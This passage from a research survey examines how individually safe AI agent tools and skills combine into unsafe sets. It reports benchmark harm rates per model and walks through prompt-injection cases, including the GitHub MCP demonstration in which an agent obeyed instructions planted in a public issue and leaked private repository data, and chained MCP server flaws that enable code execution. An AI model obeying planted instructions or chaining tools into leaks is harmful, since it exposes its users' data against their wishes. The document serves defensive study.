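Xie and colleagues published a different classification in June 2026, based on how one skill's output affects a later step. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In trust transfer, a skill's endorsement makes a later action look safe. In authorization confusion, the agent treats advice as permission. To test these mechanisms, the researchers built a benchmark of mock files, services and approval systems. They counted a run as harmful only if something in the mock environment changed, so runs in which the model only described a risky action did not count.

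| Mechanism | Tests | Average harm rate without the combination | Average harm rate with it | Range across models with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 150 cases, 9 models | 0% to 1.4% | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Trust transfer | 401 trials per model, 5 models | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Authorization confusion | 118 cases, 10 models | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

Each capability-flow case paired a skill that could only look things up with one that could change something, such as access permissions, network settings or a device. The researchers ran every case five times under each condition, including each skill alone and both together. A run counted as harmful only if the agent looked up a target and then changed it. An agent with only one of the skills could hardly do both, so the near-zero harm rates for single skills mean little.

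The rate with both skills depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful sequence in 91.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1.3% of runs, slightly less often than with the acting skill alone. Telling the agents to use both skills raised the average across models only from 33.6% to 35.9%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 0.7%, so the models that connected the two skills mostly did so without being told.

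Capability flow is a sequential action in the older classification. In the house, though, a sensor reading starts the alarm automatically, while with agent tools the model has to decide to make the second call.

In the trust transfer tests, the agent could install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. GPT-5.4 never installed it in 401 trials without an endorsement, but did so in 387 of 401 trials when a review skill had endorsed it first. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model, went from no installations to 101. But the installed skill was harmful by itself, and a good reviewer could have rejected it. The agent could also install it without the endorsement, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did in 22 trials. The harm is therefore not compositional under the removal test, because the review skill made it much more likely but it was possible without that skill.

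Trust transfer only partly fits the older classes. As in a sequential action, one skill's output leads to another action, but it does so by changing how the agent judges that action. A closer parallel is the forwarded phone call that gets past Carol's block because it appears to come from Bob.

The evidence for authorization confusion is the weakest. The agent had to approve or refuse risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and personnel. It approved 15.7% of them after reading unrelated text, and 34.0% after another skill gave a strongly worded assessment that stopped short of formal permission. But it also approved 27.0% after reading only an ordinary description of the task, with no advice from another skill. The headline 71.8% increase compares this ordinary description with the unrelated text, so it shows that context affects approvals but doesn't show that two skills combined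 badly.

Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that reported plain findings, using 52 cases that met a stricter standard. The agents approved 18.4% of requests after plain findings, 14.6% after unrelated text, 35.1% after the task description and 39.6% after strongly worded advice. The advising skill therefore seems to have added little beyond the effect of the task description.

In authorization confusion, the agent gives a different answer to the same request. None of the appliance classes covers this, because no action starts, stops or conflicts with another. The 1993 telephone benchmark's category of violated assumptions fits better, since the advising skill's author assumed that the skill's output would be treated only as advice.

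### A public issue and private repositories

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs describes a leak it staged through GitHub's official MCP server. It used demonstration repositories, so no real user lost data. One account owned a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

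The agent read the issue and followed the instructions. It collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. This included details of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

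The leak came from the combination of tools, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. An owner has good reasons to let an agent read issues, read private files and open pull requests. If the policy forbids publishing private files, and the hostile issue is a fixed part of the task, the tools for reading files and opening pull requests form a minimal unsafe pair. All the tools came from one developer, so the problem can arise without mixing tools from different developers.

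Until December 2025, users could switch on the server's tools only in groups. If one group could both read private files and write to public repositories, that group was enough to cause the harm by itself. The harm was then not compositional if each group counts as one tool, on the grounds that users could not switch off its parts separately.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks of this type to two broader weaknesses: nothing stops retrieved text from influencing the agent's later tool calls, and nothing limits tools to the access a task needs. The agent in the demonstration could read every private repository, although the user had asked only about issues in a public one.

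Invariant Labs recommended allowing an agent to use only one repository per session. This breaks the combination directly, but it also prevents legitimate work that involves two repositories. GitHub chose other measures:

- In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This could stop a leaked key but presumably not a leaked salary.
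- In December, GitHub (2025) described a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text from issues and pull requests. An instruction in plain view would pass through.
- The December release also let users switch on individual tools. A user who only wants to read issues can leave out the tools that publish.
- The same release added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds text in public repositories from anyone without permission to change the code.

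Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration by keeping the attacker's issue from reaching the model. But it also hides every other outsider's bug report from the model, and many projects keep a public issue list to collect those reports. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* reports a bug in the mode that, on a server with several users, ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

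### A git server next to a filesystem server

The harm in the GitHub case came from tools that worked as intended. In Anthropic's official git server, ordinary bugs became more serious when a second server was connected. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes the case, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) dates the report to 20 January 2026. Cyata, a security company, found three bugs:

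- The user could configure the server for one repository, but the server did not enforce that limit.
- A tool for creating repositories worked in any folder the server could reach.
- The server passed some text from the model to git without checking it, so the text could act as a command option and overwrite files.

A reviewer could find all of these flaws by examining the git server alone, and Cyata found the missing limit by reading the code. An attacker could use the flaws through prompt injection to delete files or to load private files into the model's input. The git server alone could not send those private files to the attacker.

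The attacker needed another tool to run their own program. Git can run programs specified in a repository's configuration. The git server could not write that configuration, and Anthropic's filesystem server could write it but could not run git. An agent connected to both servers could do both, so the two servers are a minimal unsafe set for this outcome. Deleting or reading files remains an ordinary flaw of the git server. Some code editors have file writing built in, and adding the git server to those was enough. In that case, by the removal test, the git server alone accounts for the same damage.

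Cyata first reported the missing limit and the repository-creating tool on 24 June 2025, but the report was not accepted. On 6 July it sent a second report showing how to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it in September. Including the dangerous combination may have changed the outcome, but the second report also contained the newly found bug with unchecked text, so the timeline doesn't prove it.

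The fixes all changed the git server. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that the maintainers removed the tool for creating repositories because the server is meant for existing ones. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects text that begins with a hyphen and checks that the text refers to a real version or branch. GitLab lists 2025.12.18 as the version that enforces the restriction to the chosen repository.

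These changes greatly reduce what the git server can contribute to an attack. But one server still writes files, and the other runs a program whose behaviour depends on files. Cyata therefore advises users to check which servers run together as well as install the update. The official severity scores are less useful for this check because each covers one flaw in one product. The repository-creating tool scored 6.5 out of 10 and the unchecked text 6.3, both "medium".

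### How far the telephone analogy holds

In Zave's formula for a telephone system, the plus sign stood for the method of combining features. In an agent, the language model does much of this combining. A telephone switch followed fixed rules, so an engineer could repeat a call and expect the same interaction. But a model chooses tool calls based on a request in ordinary language, and it may choose differently when the request is repeated.

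This makes it harder to say what correct behaviour would be. Kästner and colleagues point out that a machine-learned component has no specification that settles whether its output is right for a given input. They discuss a picture-captioning system in which one model lists the objects, another writes possible captions and a third chooses among them. When researchers corrected the list of objects for a picture of a teddy bear, the caption got worse because the system invented a person holding the bear.

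Most agent tools are ordinary programs that developers can specify and test, so the missing specification is mainly for the link between them. Kästner and colleagues don't regard this difficulty as fundamentally new, because software engineers have always worked with weak or wrong specifications. They recommend isolating components and setting a default rule for conflicts that nobody predicted, two methods from feature interaction research. For example, a car can default to the lowest speed that any of its controllers outputs, because a lower speed is usually safer. A general-purpose agent rarely has such a simple measure of safety, so default rules will probably work best for agents with a narrow job.

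The shared context is a bigger difference from telephony. Doshi and colleagues note that hosts often add each tool's output to the model's context, where it can influence all later reasoning. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) adds that text returned by a tool can act as an instruction as well as data. Telephone engineers could ignore pairs of features that never touched the same call, line or signal. Pairs of agent tools are much harder to rule out, because almost any tool that returns text can affect how the model uses any other.

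Kolberg and colleagues' remedy for appliances would work for only part of an agent. They proposed a table of which devices affect which properties of a room, such as temperature or movement. A program would use the table to stop the blinds from moving while the alarm was set. Such a table is possible because a heater warms a room regardless of who makes it. Developers could draw up a similar table of tools and the files they change, but not one for the sentences in a model's context, because a sentence's effect depends on the model and on everything else in the context.

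An agent's work also lacks a clear end. Wilson and colleagues point out that a telephone call is over when someone hangs up, but that it is less clear when a session in a house ends. An agent's context may last for one conversation, but the files it writes remain. The backup skill that Gandhi and colleagues imagine could save the login keys on Monday, and the debugging skill could publish them in a separate conversation on Friday.

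Sequential action still applies best despite these differences, and it covers more cases than before because one tool can now affect another through text. Conflicting actions can still occur wherever tools change something lasting, such as a file or a calendar. Loops can too, although limits on rounds make many of them wasteful rather than dangerous. Missed triggers matter most for safeguards that depend on a particular tool call.

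The category of shared triggers applies less well to agent tools. On a telephone switch, a busy line activated call waiting and call forwarding whether or not they were compatible. A model that finds two matching skills may detect the conflict and use only one. The category still applies fully to rules that a host applies automatically. For example, if one rule required an email directly after each update and another required a log entry directly after it, the calendar agent's host could not follow both.

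The model's judgement can also prevent harm, as with Claude Opus 4.5, which completed almost none of the capability-flow sequences. But trust transfer and authorization confusion work by influencing that judgement. The older classes don't properly cover these two interactions because a telephone switch had no judgement to influence.

Finally, Kolberg and colleagues left security out of their study and considered only services with honest purposes. The attacker described by Zhao and colleagues needs only a place to leave text that an agent will read, without access to the victim's machine or knowledge of which tools are installed. Testing the pairs of tools that people use most often is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it gives less protection against an attacker, who can choose a pair that no ordinary user would combine.

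## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

In the 1980s, computer security researchers wanted to build large secure systems, which would hold both secret and unclassified information, out of smaller ones that had already passed review. Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. He published this result in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988).

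Noninterference is a strict form of secrecy. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what ordinary users see. If a machine always responds to the same inputs in the same way, deleting the secret inputs from a run must leave the public outputs unchanged. For machines that can respond in several ways, what an ordinary user sees must never let them rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

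### Two secure systems that leak when connected

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, 1996) explains the failure with two small systems. System A receives secret messages and can send secret messages of its own at any time. At some point it sends the public message "stop". It then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far is odd or even.

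An ordinary user who sees "odd" learns nothing about what A received, because if one more secret message had come in, A could have sent one more as well, and the announcement would have been the same. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

When the two are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and A's "stop" also goes to B. Both systems count every message between them. If A receives one secret message from outside and sends two to B, A has counted three and announces "odd", while B has counted two and announces "even". Only messages from outside can make the announcements differ, so an ordinary user who sees both knows that at least one secret message came in. Each system's outgoing messages hid its count when it ran alone, but they no longer do so when the other system counts them too.

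The user learns very little here, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

### The argument step by step

The corresponding argument about agent tools has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reviewer checks each tool alone, by asking whether the host could reach a forbidden outcome with that tool and no other.
2. The policy forbids outcomes, such as a secret key becoming public. It doesn't forbid the steps that lead there, such as copying a file.
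3. Some forbidden outcomes need capabilities from more than one tool.
4. Therefore every tool in a set can pass its check while the set as a whole can reach a forbidden outcome.

The third premise is factual, and the leaked API key establishes it. The other two describe a choice about how to review tools, and a company could choose differently. For example, it could reject every tool that can send data off the machine. No set of approved tools could then leak a key, provided that the host can't send data either and no combination of the tools creates a way to do so. But the company would have to give up email, web publishing and most of what people want agents for.

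Passing every check doesn't prove that a set of tools is safe, but this doesn't establish whether unsafe sets are common.

### Spera's rules and the closure algorithm

Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional*, from March 2026, turns this argument into a theorem. The framework has a finite set V of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in S can obtain every capability in T. A subset F of the capabilities is forbidden. A starting set A is safe if its closure under these rules, cl(A), contains nothing in F.

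A short algorithm computes the closure:

1. Give each rule a counter, set to the number of capabilities the rule needs.
2. Mark the starting capabilities as reached and put them on a list.
3. Take a capability off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. If a counter falls to zero, mark whatever that rule gives as reached, and put anything new on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty. The capabilities marked as reached are the closure.

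The algorithm adds each capability to the list at most once and lowers each rule's counter at most once per precondition. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, its worst-case running time is therefore proportional to n + mk. For 100 capabilities and 1,000 rules with three preconditions each, that is about 3,100 simple steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

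The proof that safe sets can combine into an unsafe one uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Its single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f, which is forbidden. If the algorithm starts with u₁ alone, the rule's counter falls from two to one, the list is empty, and the closure is just {u₁}. Starting with u₂ alone likewise gives {u₂}. If the algorithm starts with both, the counter reaches zero and the algorithm adds f. So {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union is not. In the API key case, u₁ is the ability to copy the old configuration file into the new project, u₂ is the ability to publish that project, and f is the API key being public.

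The theorem is arguably obvious, since it only restates the rule that two things together cause harm. Spera regards this simplicity as a strength, because it shows that no amount of care over the individual parts removes the problem. That is right for reviews that follow the first two premises above, but it doesn't cover a stricter review, such as the one that rejects every tool with an outside channel.

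The framework also does not cover a tool that acts as a safeguard, or a host whose policy tightens as the user adds tools. It assumes that adding a capability never takes another away, which is true of most tools. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a related paper, states this assumption explicitly.

### Three capabilities that are harmless in every pair

Testing every pair of tools as well as every single tool would catch the API key leak. It would miss harms that need three. Take an agent with these capabilities:

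- w, reading text that outsiders wrote, such as web pages;
- p, reading the user's private data;
- m, sending messages to anyone.

Suppose the policy forbids outsiders from obtaining private data by planting instructions. Two rules describe how that could happen. First, w and p together give s, a state in which the model's context holds private data that it collected by following instructions in an outsider's text. Second, s and m together give the leak.

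| Starting capabilities | Closure | Can the outsider get the data? |
|---|---|---|
| w, p | w, p, s | No, the agent has no way to send it |
| w, m | w, m | No, the agent has nothing private to send |
| p, m | p, m | No, the agent never sees the outsider's instructions |
| w, p, m | w, p, m, s, leak | Yes |

With all three, the algorithm takes w and p off the list, which brings the first rule's counter to zero, so it adds s. Taking m and s off the list then brings the second rule's counter to zero, and the leak follows. The four rows of the table also cover the whole removal test, because every smaller set is a subset of a safe pair.

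Each rule needs at most two capabilities, but the harm requires three tools because one rule's result is a precondition of the other. A list of dangerous tool pairs can therefore be empty even when every rule involves only two capabilities.

As before, the result depends on the policy: if it forbids any disclosure of private data, p and m are already an unsafe pair.

*Safety as Computation* counts at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 "unsafe pairs" for a rule with k preconditions that leads to a forbidden capability, so a rule with three preconditions has at least three. Each pair consists of two safe sets whose union is unsafe, such as {w} and {p, m}, not two single tools. The count assumes that no smaller subset of the preconditions is already unsafe.

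### Why rules with one precondition cannot cause the effect

Tools that are safe alone are also safe together if every rule for gaining a new capability requires only one existing capability. For example, access to a folder gives access to the files in it, and access to a password file gives access to an account. If an agent reaches a forbidden capability through such rules, the chain leads back, one capability at a time, to a single capability the agent had at the start. Whichever tool supplied that starting capability could have reached the forbidden one by itself, so a reviewer who checked that tool alone should have rejected it.

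When every rule has one precondition, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B). This holds even if the closures of A and B overlap, although Spera states it only for sets whose closures don't.

Joint rules are necessary for the effect, but not sufficient. If the only joint rule is that a spreadsheet tool and a drawing tool together produce charts, and nobody forbids charts, safe sets stay safe when combined. A second paper by Spera, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the framework into Datalog, a language for querying databases. Its conclusion that "any system with conjunctive rules will exhibit non-compositional safety" is too strong, as the chart example shows.

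Combining safe sets is always safe if and only if every minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set whose proper subsets are all safe, has at most one member. If a minimal unsafe set has two or more members, splitting it into two smaller sets gives two safe sets whose union is unsafe. Conversely, if two safe sets have an unsafe union, the union contains a minimal unsafe set that doesn't fit inside either of them, so that minimal set must have at least two members.

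### Errors in Spera's further claims

Spera adds much more to the framework, and several of the additions are wrong. One is the claim that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never enlarges the closure of a larger set by more than it would enlarge the closure of a smaller one. The three-capability proof provides a counterexample. Alone, u₁ and u₂ each reach one capability, but together they reach three. So u₂ adds one capability to the empty set and two to a set that already contains u₁. Spera's proof of the claim assumes that the size of a closure always shows diminishing returns, which is false whenever a joint rule can fire. *Safety as Computation* repeats the claim.

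The mistake matters in practice because Spera uses diminishing returns to promise that an agent can choose capabilities greedily, taking whichever adds most at each step, and still get at least 63% of the best possible result. Suppose u₁ and u₂ unlock 100 further capabilities, but only together, while b₁ and b₂ each unlock one. A greedy agent with two choices will take b₁ and b₂ and reach four capabilities, although u₁ and u₂ would have given it 102.

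The removal test is a fast way to decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set, since it takes only one closure for the full set and one more for each member. Spera also states that this problem is coNP-complete, which can be true of a problem with a fast method only if P equals NP. The error comes from Spera's starting point, a problem about "minimal transversals", which are sets that meet every group on a list and have no unnecessary members. Checking one of these is also fast, since it only requires removing each member in turn and seeing whether some group is missed, but Spera takes it to be hard.

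*Coatom Enumeration in Hypergraph Horn Functions* (2026) correctly separates the easy and hard parts of a closely related problem. Using the same kind of rules, the problem is to find sets whose closure does not contain everything but would if any other element were added. Checking one candidate takes at most |V| + 1 closure computations, but listing all such sets from largest to smallest, with only a short wait between them, is impossible unless P equals NP. With unsafe combinations, too, searching among many tools is harder than checking one suspect set.

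Another hardness result fails for a similar reason. Spera calls a capability emergent if an agent can reach it only with the help of a joint rule, and claims that deciding whether a set has any emergent capabilities is P-complete. If so, parallel computing probably couldn't speed the task up much, and Spera takes this to explain why checking components separately is insufficient. But a computer can apply only the single-precondition rules, then look for one joint rule that is ready to fire and gives something new. If there isn't one, the closure is already complete, so no capability is emergent. Following single-precondition rules amounts to finding routes through a network, which computers can do very well in parallel.

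The most practical proposal in the paper is the "safe audit surface", which is meant to certify what an agent could safely acquire. One part of it lists each capability that is the only one the agent lacks to satisfy some rule, leaving out those that would unlock anything forbidden. Spera supports this with a lemma that every safe next step is on the list. The lemma is false because an agent can safely add a capability that no rule mentions, such as a clock, and that capability would not be on the list. The three-capability example also refutes it. An agent that starts with nothing can safely gain u₁, but it lacks two capabilities that the only rule requires, so the list is empty.

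Those omissions would make an agent too cautious, but a fault in another part of the audit surface could do more damage. That part ranks capabilities by how many permitted ones they would add, without excluding those that would also unlock a forbidden one. If the agent has u₁, the only entry in the ranking is u₂, the one capability it must not have. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Spera's guarantee of soundness doesn't extend to the ranking, but a developer who used the surface as a list of safe suggestions would be badly misled. Applying the filter from the first list to the ranking would fix the fault.

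The paper mentions a correction to an earlier efficiency claim but still contains the errors described here. Spera's follow-up on Datalog repeats the faulty coNP claim. The central theorem, the closure algorithm and the rule that every subset of a safe set is safe don't depend on any of the faulty results, and anyone can check them by hand.

### What the 42.6% figure measures

Spera reports that 42.6% of real multi-tool runs contain "conjunctive dependencies", meaning at least one step that needs the results of two or more others. Booking a trip, for instance, might need both a flight number and a passport number. The figure does not measure how many runs contain a dangerous combination, because the count involves no policy or forbidden outcomes.

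The data are 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, where a program inferred the prerequisites, and 36.5% in TaskBench, whose creators had labelled them. Two people checked a tenth of the ToolBench sample by hand and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Spera acknowledges that the program could overcount or undercount, and lists a replication on two more benchmarks as pending.

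In a test with realistic delays, a simple planner had a 38.2% rate of starting a joint step before all its prerequisites were ready. This scheduling mistake would normally make a task fail rather than cause a leak.

In the follow-up, Spera describes the same numbers quite differently, attributing the 900 sessions to a telephone company's system with 12 capabilities and treating each scheduling mistake as two safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden. Neither description fits the original data, which came from public benchmarks with dozens of categories of tools and had no forbidden set. The original account is much more detailed, so it is the better one to rely on. On that account, the figure suggests only that joint rules are common in ordinary tool use, so a model of agents that leaves them out will often be wrong.

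### Contracts between tools

The theorem doesn't rule out building safe systems from parts, which engineers do all the time. Their usual method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is to give each part a contract that states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) summarises a general principle for this method from Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, which lets an engineer work out from the parts' contracts whether the whole meets its own specification.

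In the API key example, the git tool's contract could guarantee that publishing a folder reveals no secrets, provided the folder contains none. The file tool's contract could guarantee that it changes only the files it is asked to change and sends nothing over the network. To prove the pair safe, someone has to show that the published folder never contains a secret. The file tool's contract doesn't guarantee this, and it can't, because the tool cannot identify which files hold secrets. The proof therefore fails before any key has leaked. The developer can then supply the missing guarantee, for example with a program that searches the folder for keys before each upload.

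Whoever wrote the git tool's contract only had to state what that tool relied on, and didn't need to know that the file tool existed. This is the advantage of contracts over a simple pass or fail. The theorem doesn't apply to contracts because the check on each tool records a condition, and someone then has to verify the conditions against the complete set of tools.

Several things have to be true for the method to work:

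- Each assumption must follow from another part's guarantee or from something the host enforces.
- The contracts must use terms in the same sense. If one tool's "secret" covers passwords and another's covers only API keys, the proof can succeed and a password still leak.
- Tools that rely on each other need extra care, because A's guarantee may depend on B's and B's on A's. The reasoning is sound if each guarantee holds for at least one step longer than the assumption behind it.
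- An engineer must be able to judge the property by looking at one run at a time. "No key leaves the machine" qualifies.

The model is the difficult part of an agent to write a contract for, because it sits between all the tools and nobody can guarantee much about which calls it will request. A proof that the agent is safe therefore has to hold whatever the model does, so the host and the tools must supply every guarantee.

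*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to the assembly of AI systems. Each component carries a machine-readable statement of its safety properties, such as a robustness score, and formal rules determine what follows when developers combine components. In a case study of a system that looks up documents before answering, a prototype blocked deployments that broke a preset policy. The approach can catch an unexpected combination only if the statements include the relevant property. For example, two tools' robustness scores wouldn't reveal that one tool copies keys into a folder the other publishes.

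### Secrecy that survives connection

Contracts of this kind don't cover noninterference, because no single run can violate it. Whether a system keeps its inputs secret depends on which other runs were possible. McLean shows this with a system that allows every possible behaviour. An ordinary user learns nothing about the secret inputs, since anything they see could have happened whatever those inputs were. If the system is then restricted to runs in which it repeats its secret input in public, it leaks everything, even though the original system also allowed each of those runs.

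Spera's subset rule therefore has no counterpart for this kind of secrecy, because removing behaviour from a system that keeps a secret can expose the secret. If an engineer removed system A's ability to send messages of its own, A's announcement would reveal whether it had received an odd number of messages.

Researchers therefore looked for secrecy properties that still hold when two systems that have them are connected. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) compares several, including McCullough's version of noninterference for systems that can respond in more than one way. The results depend on whether messages between the systems flow one way or both ways.

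| Property | What it requires | One-way connection | Two-way connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret activity can accompany any public activity | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves a possible run | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference (McCullough) | After any change to the secret inputs, some change to the secret outputs keeps the public activity possible | Survives | Can fail |
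| Restrictiveness | States that look the same in public respond in the same way and go on looking the same | Survives | Survives |
| Perfect security property | Deleting the secret events, or inserting one that could occur at that point, leaves the public events possible | Survives | Survives |

McCullough had conjectured that one-way connections were safe for noninterference, and Zakinthinos and Lee proved it in an earlier article. They also gave a method for connecting systems safely in both directions. Systems A and B fail when connected because each sends messages to the other. If B sent nothing back to A, it could still disguise its count with messages that A never received.

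Agents can't count on this exemption, because the model's shared context lets information flow both ways between almost any two tools that return text.

McCullough proposed restrictiveness as a solution in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). A restrictive system must accept any input at any time. If two of its states differ only in secret information, inputs with the same public content must lead to outputs with the same public content, and to states that still differ only in secret information. System B isn't restrictive, because a secret message that arrives immediately before "stop" changes B's count, and B has no chance to send another message before "stop" arrives.

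The proof that restrictiveness survives connection compares two copies of a connected system that differ only in their secrets. When one part of the first copy sends a message, the same part of the second copy can respond with something that looks the same in public. The receiving parts then get inputs that look the same, so they also stay alike. This holds at every step, so the copies never differ in public.

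Brackin and colleagues show that a system of restrictive parts remains restrictive when it includes a part that nobody has inspected, even a malicious one, if that part can receive information only at or below its own level of secrecy and send only to that level or above. This result matters more for agents because a language model could be treated as such a part. Once the model has read private data, its output may go only to people entitled to see that data. Information-flow control for agents works on the same principle.

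These guarantees can be too strict or too weak. Separability forbids even harmless links that the perfect security property allows, such as a secret log of public events. McLean points out that noninference allows some leaks, because a secret input may still affect what the public sees. Zakinthinos and Lee note that their comparison concerns only which events are possible. A system could satisfy separability and still leak by making some public outputs more likely when a secret is present.

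Programmers also can't assume that a property enforced by existing checking tools will still hold when programs are combined. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied the condition that several of these tools, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce. It allows leaks that depend only on whether a program keeps making progress. Two programs that each meet the condition can form an insecure system when they run side by side, even if both get a fair share of running time.

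## How common dangerous combinations are, and when agents act on them

Published measurements of dangerous tool combinations range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count combinations that could cause harm. Others count flaws they confirmed by carrying out an attack, or runs in which a model took the harmful action.

### Skill pairs in a public registry

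Wang and colleagues counted possible combinations with a framework called SkillReact. They tried to download all 5,128 skills listed on ClawHub, a public registry, and succeeded with 1,520. Most of the failures they could investigate had technical causes, such as author names their program misread.

SkillReact's scanner labels each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or starting other programs. It then compares the labels with the researchers' ten forbidden combinations, which they call patterns. The scanner found that 869 skills completed a pattern on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) complete at least one pattern.

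| Pattern | Capabilities it combines | Pairs flagged | Upheld by a human auditor, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send over the network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, send over the network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, send over the network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, send over the network | 6,996 | 5 |
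| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send over the network | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Use the network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, use the network, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept incoming connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

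Each three-capability pattern contains a two-capability pattern. For example, the lethal trifecta contains credential theft, and the dropper contains the persistent backdoor. Any set of skills that completes a pattern therefore includes one or two skills that complete a pattern by themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger sets might reveal further risks, but with these ten patterns the scanner could never find a harm that needs three skills.

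The scanner labels each skill by searching its code and documentation for fixed pieces of text. A web address in the code counts as network access, and so does the phrase "call an API". Even a statement that a skill needs no API keys can produce a false label. The researchers chose to accept many false labels so that the scanner would miss few correct ones.

As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labeled 50 of the skills. Its agreement with the original labels averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.50 for sending data over the network but only 0.03 for reading files, and those two labels make up the most common pattern.

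False labels inflate the share of pairs that the scanner flags, but they also shrink the pool of skills. Some of the 869 skills that failed alone were presumably wrongly excluded because of a false label, and nobody counted the pairs they would form.

### From flagged pairs to real risks

A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits, each a match between one pair and one pattern. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 hits for each pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged all 200, and then a human auditor decided each one. The auditor upheld a hit if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

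The auditor upheld 39 of the 200. Weighting each pattern by how often it occurs gives an upheld rate of 18.2%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The interval is wide because data exfiltration accounts for 43% of all hits, and the estimate for that pattern is based on two upheld cases out of 20. A third upheld case would have raised the overall rate by about two percentage points.

The audit also relied on one person, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The auditor never overruled the models on the 159 hits where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, or their agreement may have swayed the auditor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would take a second auditor and a round in which people judge the hits before seeing the models' verdicts.

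The 18.2% figure applies to hits, but users would rather know the share of pairs that are risky. Wang and colleagues multiply 18.2% by 22.25% to get 4.05%, or about 8,600 risky pairs. They assume that a pair's hits are either all real or all false, but the calculation also requires real and false pairs to have the same number of hits on average. For example, if one flagged pair has three real hits and another has a single false hit, three quarters of the hits are real but only half of the pairs are.

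Real risks may well cluster in the same pairs, because a pair that completes the lethal trifecta automatically gets hits for data exfiltration and credential theft too. The true share could therefore be below 4.05%. It could also be as high as about 6.8% if every real hit belongs to a different pair. Both numbers depend on the 18.2% figure, which is uncertain.

### Tools that can supply one link of a leak

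Zhao and colleagues surveyed individual MCP tools instead of pairs, checking 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers for the three capabilities that a leak by prompt injection needs. A language model read the tools' descriptions and human reviewers checked its judgements, which left 5,666 tools that might have one of these capabilities. The researchers then ran those tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and confirmed that 1,062 had one, or 8.7% of all the tools surveyed.

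Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Most performed ordinary functions, such as fetching a web page or sending an email. They came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total. That is the share of servers that could contribute to a leak, but almost all of them would have to be combined with another server to cause one, because only two tools and two servers had all three capabilities.

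The survey probably missed some usable tools. About 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others needed elaborate supporting software to run.

The researchers built ten chains of three tools each to test whether such tools combine in practice. Nine chains used tools picked at random from different servers, and one used a single email server for all three steps. The researchers planted instructions in a web page or email, let the agent run without asking for confirmation, and tried each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

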